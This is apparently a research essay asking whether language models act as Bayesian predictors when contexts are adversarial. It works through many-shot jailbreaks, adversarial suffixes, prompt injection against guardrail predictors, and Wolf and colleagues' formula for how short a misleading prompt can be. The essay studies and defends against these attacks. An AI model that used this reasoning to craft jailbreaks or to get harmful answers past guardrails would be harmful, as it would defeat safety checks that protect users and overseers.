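# Do language models behave like Bayesian predictors on adversarial contexts?

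## What a Bayesian predictor is, and what makes a context adversarial

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) after any stretch of text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters until it predicts a very large body of text well. Researchers often describe the trained network as an approximate Bayesian predictor. In this description, the network assigns probabilities to several possible sources of the text, such as a physics textbook, a letter from a child or a courteous assistant, and updates them with each new token to favour the sources that best account for the words so far. It is less settled whether this description holds when someone chooses the text to mislead the network.

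Some proposals for safe AI depend on whether the trained networks in use behave like Bayesian predictors, because their guarantees concern ideal Bayesian predictors. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. It keeps a weighted list of models of the demonstrator. At each step it takes the few best-supported models, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and uses the remaining probability for asking the demonstrator what to do. They proved that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the program in charge, except in a failure case whose probability the designer can make small. The proof assumes that the true demonstrator is on the list, which they concede is often unrealistic.

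*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a more ambitious plan called Scientist AI, a machine with no goals of its own that answers questions with probabilities. Perfectly optimizing its Bayesian training objective would fix a single correct probability for every question. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave a safety argument for the predictor at the centre of this plan. The predictor also serves as a guardrail. It estimates how much harm an answer would do, and the system withholds the answer if the estimate is too high. If a question's wording pushed the estimate low enough, the system would release a harmful answer. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the system will read) from their argument, and they think a single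 pass through a neural network may be brittle on unfamiliar input.

### Two writers and one prompt

The ideal in these arguments is a Bayes mixture, a predictor that averages the forecasts of several possible sources, called components, weighting each by its current probability of being the true source. A component's prior is its weight before the context arrives, and its posterior is its weight afterwards. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the probability that the component gave to the text that appeared, rescaled so that all the posteriors add up to one.

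Suppose a prompt contains exchanges in which a user makes requests that an assistant should decline, and only two writers could have written the assistant's replies. The writer called "refuses" complies with such requests one time in five, while the writer called "complies" does so four times in five. The prior is 0.99 for "refuses" and 0.01 for "complies". In this example, the lopsided prior represents the effect of post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the initial training on prediction and teach a model, among other things, to refuse some requests.

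Now the prompt shows a compliant reply. The "complies" writer is four times as likely as the other writer to produce such a reply, so the odds in favour of "complies" rise from 1:99 to 4:99. A second example raises them to 16:99 and a third to 64:99, which is a posterior of about 0.39 for "complies". A fourth raises them to 256:99, or about 0.72, so "complies" is now the more probable writer.

The same calculation is easier to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights, because independent pieces of evidence then add together. With base-two logarithms, the unit is the bit. "Complies" starts at −6.63 bits, and each compliant example adds two bits.

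| Compliant examples read | Log-odds of "complies" (bits) | Posterior of "complies" | Forecast that the next reply complies | Log loss if it does (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.63 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 2.28 |
| 1 | −4.63 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 2.16 |
| 2 | −2.63 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1.82 |
| 3 | −0.63 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3.37 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 13.37 | 0.9999 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

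The posterior barely moves at first, then shifts to "complies" within two or three examples, then levels off, even though each example adds the same two bits of evidence. A stronger prior against "complies" delays the shift by less than one might hope. If "complies" had started at a probability of one in a million, ten examples would still have raised it to about 50%.

Log loss, in the last column, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. It measures surprise, and prediction training reduces it. Regret is the extra log loss compared with a stated, better-informed predictor. A predictor that knew from the start that the "complies" component was generating the text would have a log loss of 0.32 bits on each compliant reply, so the mixture's regret on the first one is 1.96 bits. The mixture's total regret against "complies" can never exceed 6.64 bits,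 the logarithm of one over that component's prior, however hostile the text is.

### Why a prompt looks like evidence

In-context learning is a change in a model's predictions caused by examples in the prompt, while the model's parameters stay fixed. It puzzled people because developers had trained these models to continue text, not explicitly to learn from examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offered the account that most later work builds on. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish". The paper's explanation starts from the training documents. A biography remains a biography throughout, so a network that predicts documents well has to infer what kind it is reading. The examples in a prompt trigger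 the same inference, and the posterior concentrates on the task they share.

Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for an artificial world in which every document comes from one of a family of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with an unobserved state. As the number of examples grows, the ideal predictor's top answer becomes the correct one, provided that each example adds more information about the task than the prompt's odd format removes. In a biography, an occupation tends to follow "German" and "Mahatma Gandhi" hardly ever does, so even an innocent list of examples is improbable text by the standards of the training data. The proof also requires that the separator between examples not favour one task much over another. Xie and colleagues note that an adversarial separator could look like part of the input, but they exclude this case by assumption, so the proof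 does not cover an attacker who uses such a separator.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give the standard reason to expect a real network to approximate a Bayesian predictor. If each training sequence is generated by drawing a source at random and then drawing text from it, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the Bayes mixture over those sources. A flexible enough network, trained to convergence, should therefore approximate that mixture. They note that this can fail if the network is too small, the data is too limited, the optimization is imperfect, or the inputs are unlike the training distribution. The last condition matters most for adversarial contexts, because the guarantee concerns average loss. A context that appears once in a trillion documents contributes almost nothing to that average,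 so training does little to correct the network's predictions there.

For large language models, the components are usually taken to be kinds of author or character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, treats the AI assistant as one of many characters that a network learns to simulate from its training text. Marks and colleagues note that in 2021 Askell and colleagues got a rudimentary assistant out of a purely predictive model by placing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. The refuse-and-comply calculation applies here too, but with a useful result. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely persona selection explains an assistant's behaviour.

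The claim at issue concerns only the forecasts a trained network makes as it reads. A good match between those forecasts and a posterior mean does not mean that training itself performs Bayesian updating over the network's parameters. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) also notes that Xie and colleagues did not prove that arbitrary natural-language prompts trigger Bayesian inference.

### Contexts outside the ordinary

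A many-shot prompt holds dozens to hundreds of examples of one behaviour. It extends the table above with more rows and needs no clever wording. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model such prompts with two components, a target character and its complement, and use the same sum of prior log-odds and evidence. To fit real models, they have to discount the evidence so that later examples count for less than earlier ones. The measured many-shot curves show this departure from the simple sum.

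An adversarial suffix works with far less text. It is a short string, found by automated search, that changes a model's response when added to a request. It often looks like gibberish, but it could still change a rational reader's mind. Suppose that each of twenty tokens is only one and a half times as probable under "complies" as under "refuses". Together they supply 11.7 bits, enough to raise the probability of "complies" from 0.01 to 0.97. The search looks through a huge number of strings for small advantages like these. Genewein and colleagues show that if the desired behaviour belongs to a single source in the training mixture, some sequence of ordinary tokens will concentrate an ideal Bayesian predictor's posterior on that source. Their argument applies only to ordinary tokens, not to soft prefixes, which are sequences of tuned input vectors that correspond to no token.

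Both of these are usually out-of-distribution contexts, meaning contexts that the training distribution would produce rarely or never, whether an attacker wrote them or they came about by accident. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even an ideal predictor has a weakness here. For any model of a trustworthy demonstrator, there is a second model that behaves identically until some event that has never yet happened, and then behaves quite differently. Data from before the event fits both models equally well, so however much of it there is, the ratio of their weights stays what it was in the prior. If the prior favours short programs and the second model is only slightly longer, it keeps a significant share of the weight. When the event happens, an ideal imitator must therefore give some probability to conduct that the demonstrator would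 never have shown.

### When a failure counts against the Bayesian account

A model that reads one of these contexts and complies with a request it ought to decline may have updated correctly on strange evidence. In the example, the stated prior and likelihoods imply a forecast of 0.63 for compliance after four compliant replies, so the inference is correct even if the developer dislikes the result.

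The update may also be correct while the prior or the family of components does not fit the situation. An attacker who writes the earlier replies himself supplies no evidence about how the assistant behaves, and a mixture of two writers cannot represent that. A third component, "staged", can. Under it, the earlier replies are invented and comply four times in five, while the real assistant still complies only one time in five. We give "staged" a prior of 0.09, subtracted from the prior of "refuses". "Staged" and "complies" predict the prompt equally well, so the odds stay at nine to one in favor of "staged" however long the prompt gets. After ten examples the forecast of compliance is 0.26, compared with 0.80 for the two-writer mixture. The smaller mixture is misspecified, which means that none of its components is the true source of the data.

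Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, give a clear example of this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In training, every symbol stood for a pair of parts that evolved independently. In the test, they shuffled the labels, which destroyed the independence, and gave neither the network nor the exact Bayes mixture for the training family any information about the change. The mixture covered only sources with independent parts, so it could not fit the shuffled source however long the sequence. They calculated that in one setting it would keep losing 2.237 bits per symbol compared with a predictor that used the true source. After 1,024 symbols, the mixture's regret was 2.299 bits and the network's was 2.309, so the network predicted badly but matched the Bayes mixture almost perfectly.

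The remaining possibility is that the network fails in a way that a Bayesian predictor would not. If both writers are equally likely to produce a suffix, it does not change the log-odds, and the predicted probability of compliance should stay at 0.21. If the network's prediction jumps to 0.9, no reweighting of those two writers can explain it.

A wrong answer is evidence against the Bayesian account only if the reference Bayesian predictor, which is the exact Bayes mixture for the training distribution, would have answered differently on the same context. Good behaviour can also be evidence against the account. If a network kept refusing after ten compliant examples, when the reference predictor's probability of compliance had risen to 0.80, the network would be safer than the account predicts, and the mismatch would still count against the account. Feder and Urbanke make this comparison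 directly by running both predictors on the same sequences and subtracting one loss from the other. The network can have the lower loss when test conditions differ from the training prior.

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of a large language model's training text, so nobody can write down the reference Bayesian predictor to compare the model with. If researchers choose the mixture's components and priors after seeing the model's answer, they can construct a mixture that would have given that answer, so the match is not evidence that the model is Bayesian. The comparison is informative only when the reference is fixed beforehand, which is possible for small networks trained on artificial data. For large models, researchers have to rely on weaker tests, which look for properties that a Bayes mixture would have whatever its prior.

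## What theory promises for a Bayes mixture and for a trained network

One property of a Bayes mixture holds on any text, including text from an attacker who knows exactly how the mixture works. Write ξ(x) for the probability that the mixture gives to a whole text x, μ(x) for the probability that one of its components gives to x, and w for that component's prior. The mixture's probability is a weighted sum over all its components, and no term in the sum is negative. Dropping every term but one therefore leaves

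ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x), for every text x.

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, call this inequality, known as dominance, the most important property of a Bayes mixture. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns it into a statement about log loss:

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μ(x) + log(1/w).

The log loss on a text is the sum of the log losses on its tokens, so the mixture's total regret against the component is at most log(1/w). This gives the earlier figure of 6.64 bits for the "complies" writer, whose prior is 0.01. The proof makes no assumption about who chose x or how, so the limit holds even if an attacker picks each token after seeing the mixture's forecast.

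Suppose one component of the mixture predicts a particular text with certainty. If that component's prior is 0.01, the mixture's total log loss on the text is at most log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. Each time the mixture gives the next token a probability of one half or less, it incurs at least one bit of loss, so this can happen at most six times, however long the text is.

A stronger result holds when the component is the source of the text. The expected squared difference between the mixture's forecasts and the source's, summed over all future tokens, is then at most ln(1/w), so the difference converges to zero with probability one. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* extended such bounds from log loss to decisions under any bounded loss. His *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* showed that these bounds are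 tight and that no other predictor has significantly smaller bounds.

These guarantees compare the mixture with its own components. If every component predicts badly, as happened when Feder and Urbanke shuffled the labels, the mixture can predict badly forever without violating the bound.

### After an attacker has chosen the prefix

Bayes' rule gives an exact version of the bound. The posterior of a component after text x is w · μ(x)/ξ(x), and rearranging this gives

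regret against the component on x = log(posterior / prior).

The change in a component's log weight, in bits, equals the mixture's total log loss on the text minus the component's. If the weight has grown by three bits, for example, the mixture's loss is three bits higher than the component's. A decrease in weight means the mixture has predicted the text better than the component did.

If an attacker writes the prefix, the same proof applies to the text that follows, with each component's posterior after the prefix in place of its prior. The regret against a component on that text is therefore at most log(1/posterior). The attacker can make the posterior very small, so the bound can be large. The table shows how the weight on the "refuses" writer from the earlier example changes from its initial 0.99 as compliant replies are added to the prefix.

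| Compliant replies in the prefix | Weight of "refuses" afterwards | Limit on later regret against "refuses" (bits) | Refusals in a row that bring its weight back above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 1.84 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 5.41 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.00009 | 13.37 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.00000000009 | 33.37 | 17 |

The original limit of 0.01 bits still holds for the whole text. On the ten compliant replies, the mixture's log loss was 13.36 bits lower than the log loss of "refuses", so it can lose about that much more than "refuses" afterwards and still meet the limit. Its good predictions of the attacker's text offset its bad predictions of the reply the developer cares about. Log loss counts every token equally, but one harmful reply may be all the attacker wants. The worst-case bound therefore limits total log loss but does not stop an attacker from moving nearly all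 the weight to a bad component.

A richer family of components reduces the damage. Chernov and colleagues studied Solomonoff's mixture, which contains every computable source and gives each one a prior that halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. They proved that after any prefix x, the later regret against a computable source μ is at most

K(μ given x) + K(length of x) + a constant,

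where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the thing in brackets. The proof uses components that treat the first stretch of text as coming from anywhere and then switch to the forecasts of μ. Specifying the switch costs only the bits needed to state its position, at most about 40 for a prefix of a million tokens. In the two-writer mixture, by contrast, every further compliant example raises the limit by two bits.

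A helpful prefix lowers the bound. Chernov and colleagues give the example of a sequence that repeats one random colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. The bound is about 6.3 million bits before the first image and drops to a constant after it.

Solomonoff's mixture is uncomputable, and its guarantee still allows harm, since forty bits of regret are more than enough for a bad first reply. The switching components limit how long the mixture keeps predicting badly once ordinary text resumes, but they do not ensure that its first prediction after the prefix is good.

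### An imitator that forged replies do not teach

An imitator can get a guarantee for each individual step by using the lowest of several forecasts instead of their average. The conservative imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior. It keeps a model on a short list if that model's posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of all models ranked at or above it. If the true model of the demonstrator has prior w, it stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it is there, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the demonstrator would in the same context, because the imitator uses the lowest forecast on the list. The theorem does not restrict the environment, so this also holds in contexts that an attacker has arranged.

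The imitator also updates its posterior only on actions that the demonstrator actually chose, and treats the rest of the history as context for those choices. An attacker therefore can't change the weights by inventing a record of the demonstrator's behaviour. The two-writer mixture has no such protection, and neither does a language model by default, since earlier replies in a prompt can change its forecast no matter who wrote them.

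The price is a large number of possible questions. The theorem limits the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking the demonstrator to

(number of actions) · (24/w + 12) / α³.

With two actions, a prior of 0.01 for the true demonstrator and α set to 0.00001, which keeps the chance of failure to one in a thousand, the bound comes to about 5 × 10¹⁸. The imitator did far better than this bound suggests in the paper's simulation, where it used about half a million models of how a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent about 487 times on average, and no client left.

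Cohen and colleagues give no general advice on setting α, because the right value depends on the prior probability of the true demonstrator, which is unknown. Their result on unlikely events also requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

### How long a misleading prompt has to be

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to behave in ways it was trained to avoid. Its framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. The framework represents the language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component with prior w and a well-behaved component with prior 1 − w.

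The theorem needs two further assumptions. After every prompt, the ill-behaved component's average score must be no higher than some negative number γ. The two components must also remain distinguishable: on text from the ill-behaved component, however long, the next sentence must on average add more than β to that component's log-odds. Wolf and colleagues use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, equals 1.44 bits. For any margin ε above zero, they prove that a prompt of

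(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β sentences

exists after which the model's average score is below γ + ε.

The proof considers text sampled from the ill-behaved component. Each sentence adds more than β to the log-odds on average, so the evidence cancels the prior after roughly log(1/w)/β sentences. The remaining terms in the bound provide the margin. In the two-writer example, replies sampled from "complies" add 1.2 bits each on average, because one in five is a refusal that subtracts two bits. About five or six replies make the odds even. An attacker who leaves out the refusals gains two bits from every reply and needs fewer, which is why Wolf and colleagues describe their lengths as upper limits.

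The required prompt length depends on the prior only through its logarithm, so making bad behaviour a hundred times rarer lengthens the prompt by 4.6/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/w) is between 18 and 30 (a prior between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion) and that β is between 5 and 20. With a margin of 0.1, the formula then gives a prompt of one to seven sentences.

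They also worked out what some common defences add:

- If the developer places a fixed prompt that encourages good behaviour before the user's text, the required length grows in proportion to the length of that prompt.
- If the system generates n replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only log(n)/β more sentences.
- In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component, and the user has to outweigh them.

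The mixture assumption excludes no distribution over texts, since one can split any of them into two parts. The theorem depends mainly on how distinguishable those parts are. If the evidence per sentence shrinks as the text grows, the required length can rise faster than log(1/w). Wolf and colleagues show that a version of the theorem still holds when the evidence declines as a power of the length. But if the evidence shrinks so fast that its sum never reaches log(1/w), the argument does not show that a misleading prompt of any length exists.

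The "staged" writer from the earlier example has this effect. It belongs on the well-behaved side but predicts the invented examples as well as "complies" does, so further examples soon stop distinguishing the two sides. Whether the theorem applies to a given model thus depends on whether the model's distribution contains a component like "staged". The theorem would also not apply if the bad component had a prior of exactly zero, but training would have to remove the behaviour altogether to achieve that.

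The same paper tested the theorem only indirectly, because there is no natural way to extract components from a language model. Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta, to stand in for the well-behaved component, and a copy fine-tuned on disagreeable statements to stand in for the ill-behaved one. They estimated β between the two models at about 20. On text from the disagreeable copy, the chat model's predictions moved towards that copy's within a few sentences, and the fitted value of log(1/w)/β was about three. A default prompt encouraging good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence.

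These measurements show evidence accumulating quickly in one model, but they do not show that the chat model's distribution contains a component like the fine-tuned copy. In the same experiment, the original model, before post-training, had a β one fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training may lower the prior of bad behaviour while making that behaviour easier to distinguish. If so, a model that misbehaves less often without provocation would not necessarily take a longer prompt to mislead.

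### Why training yields the mixture only on average

The worst-case bound applies to a trained network only as far as the network's forecasts match the mixture's. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, set out the formula behind the earlier argument that they should match. Text from randomly drawn sources follows the mixture ξ as a whole, and on that text the average extra log loss of any other predictor ρ is

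average of [log ξ(x) − log ρ(x)] = D(ξ‖ρ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so no other predictor has an average loss as low as the mixture's.

The divergence over whole texts is a sum over the contexts c in which the network makes a prediction:

D(ξ‖ρ) = sum over c of ξ(c) · D(ξ(next token | c) ‖ ρ(next token | c)).

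The average loss weights each error by how often its context occurs. A 10-bit error means that the network gives the tokens that follow roughly a thousandth of the probability they should have. If the network makes an error of this size on every context in a set with a total probability of one in a billion, those errors add 0.00000001 bits to the average loss.

A difference of that size would be undetectable in any realistic training run. Feder and Urbanke report gaps of under 0.01 bits per token between their largest networks and the exact Bayesian answer. That is an excellent match, but the gaps are still a million times larger than this difference. An average gap of 0.01 bits could include 10-bit errors on one context in a thousand. An attacker who searches for such contexts can use them every time, so their rarity in the training text offers no protection.

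The argument allows for failures on rare contexts but does not imply that they occur. A network that has learned a general rule for counting evidence may apply it correctly to text it was not trained on, and the networks in the shuffled-label test did follow the mixture on sources outside the training family. A network's behavior off the training distribution depends on its architecture and on how training generalizes, and the loss identity describes neither. The identity also applies only to training on log loss. Reinforcement learning during post-training rewards whole replies instead, so the identity does not show that a post-trained model is close to any Bayes mixture.

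### Prompts that training text would hardly contain

Xie and colleagues proved a theorem about how an ideal predictor handles a list of examples, which is already improbable text. In their artificial setting, each task is a hidden Markov model, and a prompt contains n examples of k tokens each. The theorem requires that the average evidence for the true task over each rival task, summed across the k tokens of an example, exceed two penalties, one for the abrupt start of each example and one for the separator. If this condition holds, each rival's weight relative to the true task shrinks exponentially in n, so the predictor's top answer eventually becomes the correct one.

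Besides the condition on separators, the theorem assumes that the prompt's task belongs to the training family and that every hidden state can follow every other under that task, so no prompt has zero probability. It also requires examples to begin much as text would after a separator. Finally, it assumes that the network fits the training distribution exactly, which excludes the errors on rare contexts that a low average loss cannot rule out.

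Xie and colleagues show that when tasks are too similar to tell apart, the remaining error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of each example. Their results cover which answer the predictor ranks first, but not the probability it assigns to that answer. They also don't guarantee protection against an attacker, because the "correct" answer is whatever fits the examples. If the examples show an assistant complying and the conditions hold, the theorem implies that the ideal predictor will come to favour compliance.

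The experiments in the same paper suggest that the assumption of exact fit matters. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about ten million tokens from a mixture of five hidden Markov models, then gave them prompts with 64 examples, which the training text would rarely contain. In one setting, transformers with 12 and 16 layers both reached a loss of 1.33 on held-out text from the same mixture and answered 81% and 85% of the prompts correctly. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time into a fixed-size memory, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly.

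In-context learning failed completely on prompts from five tasks outside the training family. That failure alone is weak evidence about whether the networks were Bayesian, because the exact Bayes mixture for the training family has no component for those tasks.

### What counts as evidence for a Bayesian predictor

Calling a language model Bayesian is uninformative without further conditions. An autoregressive model predicts text one token at a time, and the product of its forecasts gives every text a probability. This distribution is already a Bayes mixture with one component whose prior is one, so no observation could show that the model isn't a Bayes mixture. Any model's distribution can also be split into two parts, as Wolf and colleagues do, which gives a mixture whose weights obey Bayes' rule exactly.

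The claim becomes testable once someone states which components are in the mixture and what their priors are. Feder and Urbanke do this for their artificial sources, and add that if pretraining data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, there is no Bayesian reference for the network to match. Given the components and priors, an experimenter can check five consequences.

The most direct check is to run the network and the reference Bayesian predictor on the same context and compare their forecasts, ideally using the full probabilities. This is because on text from outside the training distribution, the network can match or even beat the reference's average loss while giving different forecasts. Averaging over ordinary contexts can also hide large errors on rare ones. Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss does not establish that the network computes a posterior, since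 some other procedure might produce the same numbers.

Evidence should also add up in log-odds. If the examples are independent given the component, each one shifts the log-odds between two components by the same amount wherever it appears in the prompt. An experimenter sees only the forecasts, so they must first calculate the component weights. In the two-writer example, the weight of "complies" is the forecast of compliance minus 0.2, divided by 0.6. If the experimenter tests the forecasts directly, even a perfect Bayesian predictor will seem to fail. The first compliant reply raises the log-odds of the forecast by 0.15 bits and the third raises them by 0.96, although each adds exactly two bits to the log-odds of the component.

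The additivity check can also miss real departures from Bayesian prediction, because a tally that gives every example the wrong weight is still additive. The check can also count against a model that is right to discount later examples. Discounting may be correct if the model's components include writers who repeat themselves, since their tenth example adds little new information.

When data are exchangeable, meaning their probability does not depend on their order, rearranging the examples should not change the final forecast. For example, an exact Bayesian predictor for a coin of unknown bias needs only the numbers of heads and tails. However, a predictor that ignores its context also gives the same forecast for every order, as does one that counts correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from the counts. Exchangeability also implies the martingale property, which researchers have used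 to test large language models.

Failing the check is informative only if the reference predictor gives the same forecast whatever the order, and most text is not exchangeable. Genewein and colleagues studied coins whose bias changes at unannounced moments, so the correct forecast depends on which results came last. Even the examples in Xie and colleagues' prompts are not independent under the training distribution. The accuracy of their 4-layer transformer varied by 10 to 40% between orderings of the same four examples, but we cannot tell how much of that variation was network error without the exact Bayesian forecast for each ordering.

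A mixture's forecast is a weighted average of its components' forecasts, so in any context it must lie between the lowest and highest of them. Checking this doesn't require knowing the prior, which makes the check useful on adversarial text, because an attacker who shifts the weights still cannot move the average outside that range. The check rules out little when the family of components is broad. If the components include coins of every bias, for example, any forecast between zero and one is allowed.

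A network can also stay within the range at each step while making predictions that no posterior would produce. In their work on prompt tuning, Genewein and colleagues considered an ideal predictor trained on coins of every bias. No sequence of flips makes it the best predictor for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, because its posterior over biases always has a single peak. A network that switched to the two-coin forecasts after some prefix would still pass the range check at every flip.

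Finally, a Bayes mixture cannot ignore evidence that separates its components, and the worst-case bound gives a numerical test of this. If a network's total regret against a component of prior w exceeds log(1/w) on any text, the network is not that mixture. Suppose a network keeps forecasting compliance at 0.21 however many compliant replies it reads. Its regret against "complies" grows by 1.93 bits per reply and passes the 6.64-bit limit on the fourth. The test detects only large total losses, so a network that uses half the evidence may reach the right component late without crossing the limit. To detect this, an experimenter can remove or change a single informative example and compare the shift in the network's forecast with the shift in the reference predictor's. The comparison has to come early in the prompt, because once a component has nearly all the weight, even an exact Bayesian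 forecast hardly responds to one more example in its favour.

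## Small networks compared with an exact Bayesian answer

Comparing a network with the reference Bayesian predictor on the same context requires a training distribution with a known formula. Researchers therefore generate the training data with a program that draws a new source from a fixed family for each sequence. The network can learn only what all the sequences share, which is the family and the prior over its members. The Bayesian predictor is given the family and prior, so on a new sequence each predictor has only the source left to infer.

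Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, turned this set-up into a practical method. The user chooses a prior and trains a transformer on datasets sampled from it. The trained network then approximates the Bayesian prediction for a new dataset without further training.

In 2023 Genewein and colleagues tested networks on a harder task, predicting sequences of 256 flips from a coin whose bias changes at unannounced moments. A predictor has to infer both when the bias changed and what it is now, and the exact answer can be computed efficiently only for certain rules about when changes occur. One such rule puts a change at the halfway point with probability one half, then treats each half in the same way, and so on. Another allows every possible division of the sequence. The team trained transformers, LSTMs and plain recurrent networks ten times each.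 With the second rule, every network in every run matched the exact predictor almost perfectly. With the halving rule, the best runs came close, though the plain recurrent networks did slightly worse.

They then tested the networks on sequences up to 4,096 flips long. The gap between every architecture and the exact predictor grew as the sequences got longer, and it grew least for the LSTMs. Part of this growth comes from the halving rule, which puts changes in different places when the sequence is longer. *Universal priors* (2026), which studies the estimation of many quantities drawn from one unknown distribution, found that a transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator under its training prior. For longer inputs, its theory assumes a modified posterior in which the likelihood is raised to a power. In log-odds, this multiplies every piece of evidence by the same factor.

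In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks to approximate Solomonoff's mixture, using data generated by universal Turing machines, idealized computers that can run any program. They could compare the networks with an exact Bayesian mixture only on simpler families of data sources. Feder and Urbanke note that transformers and LSTMs reached the same loss as the exact mixture on one such family, in which the number of earlier symbols that affect the next one varies.

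### Sources with something to share

In many of these earlier families, a predictor can learn what follows one token without looking at what follows the others. Feder and Urbanke built sources in which observations in one place help with predictions elsewhere. The main ones are:

- Coins. One network trained on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, each equally likely, and another on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1.
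- A product source. Each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of parts, and each part has eight possible values. The two parts follow separate Markov chains, processes in which the next value depends only on the current one. A predictor that uses this fact has to learn two 8-by-8 tables of probabilities instead of one 64-by-64 table.
- A product source with a hidden encoding. There are 16 tokens, and the program redraws the table that matches tokens to pairs for every sequence.
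- A shared-base source. Some of its 64 tokens are common throughout a sequence and others are rare, as with words. Each token then modifies these shared preferences in its own way to determine what follows it.

For each predictor, they calculated the regret compared with a predictor that has the true parameters of the source. The gap to Bayes is the network's regret minus the reference predictor's, which equals

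gap = average of log2 [reference's probability for the next token / network's probability for it].

On sequences from the training distribution, the gap is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, so a gap near zero means that they nearly agree. On altered sources, the forecasts can disagree even when the gap is near zero.

The coin experiments provide a simple way to check whether a network learned its prior. Feder and Urbanke ran both coin networks on the same sequences from coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the network trained on only those two biases was 2.293 bits lower than the other network's. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

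### Structure that a network has to discover

The hidden encoding is much harder. The reference predictor sums over 259,459,200 distinct ways of matching tokens to pairs, which no network of this size could list. Feder and Urbanke trained two networks of each size, and the table gives both results.

| Predictor | Training sequences (millions) | Regret after 1,024 tokens (bits) | Total gap over 1,024 predictions (bits) |
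|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 6.4 | 0.143 and 0.134 | 108 and 105 |
| Two layers | 25.6 | 0.128 and 0.120 | 100 and 99 |
| Four layers | 25.6 | 0.107 and 0.056 | 89 and 37 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 | 0.040 and 0.040 | 9.6 and 8.5 |
| Reference Bayesian predictor | – | 0.038 | 0 |

A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs and treats the 16 tokens as a single Markov chain has a regret of 0.124 bits at the same point. The two-layer networks with shorter training did slightly worse, so they had gained little or nothing from the hidden structure. Four times as much training reduced the first network's gap only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits. In an eight-layer network, doubling the training reduced the gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. The larger networks are also wider and used a different learning rate schedule, so the extra layers may not explain all of the improvement.

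The eight-layer networks were furthest from the reference after 256 tokens, with a gap of 0.022 to 0.025 bits, about ten times the gap at 1,024. Feder and Urbanke point out that the posterior over encodings is neither flat nor settled at 256 tokens, which makes the forecast hardest to imitate. A search for contexts where such a network departs from the mixture might therefore start with prefixes that leave the posterior only partly settled.

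Deeper networks showed a similar improvement on the shared-base source. After 64 tokens, the gap was as large as 0.220 bits for two-layer networks and below 0.007 bits for eight-layer ones.

### Two tests within the training family

A procedure that resembles the Bayesian one only on average could still produce a good learning curve. Feder and Urbanke therefore used the reference predictor to work out what a network should do in four more specific situations, then measured what it did. Two of the tests use ordinary sequences from the training family.

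The first test used only positions where the current token had just appeared for the first time, so the sequence contained no example of what follows it. In the shared-base source, where tokens have shared preferences about what follows them, the rest of the sequence still shows which tokens are common. After 64 tokens in one setting, the reference predictor beat a uniform guess by 0.799 bits and the network beat it by 0.793 bits. The control used a source whose tokens have no shared preferences, so a uniform guess is the correct forecast. The network's loss there was within about 0.0005 bits of the uniform guess's loss. In one such setting, a predictor based on token counts did 0.337 bits worse than the uniform guess, because it treats chance differences in frequency as real.

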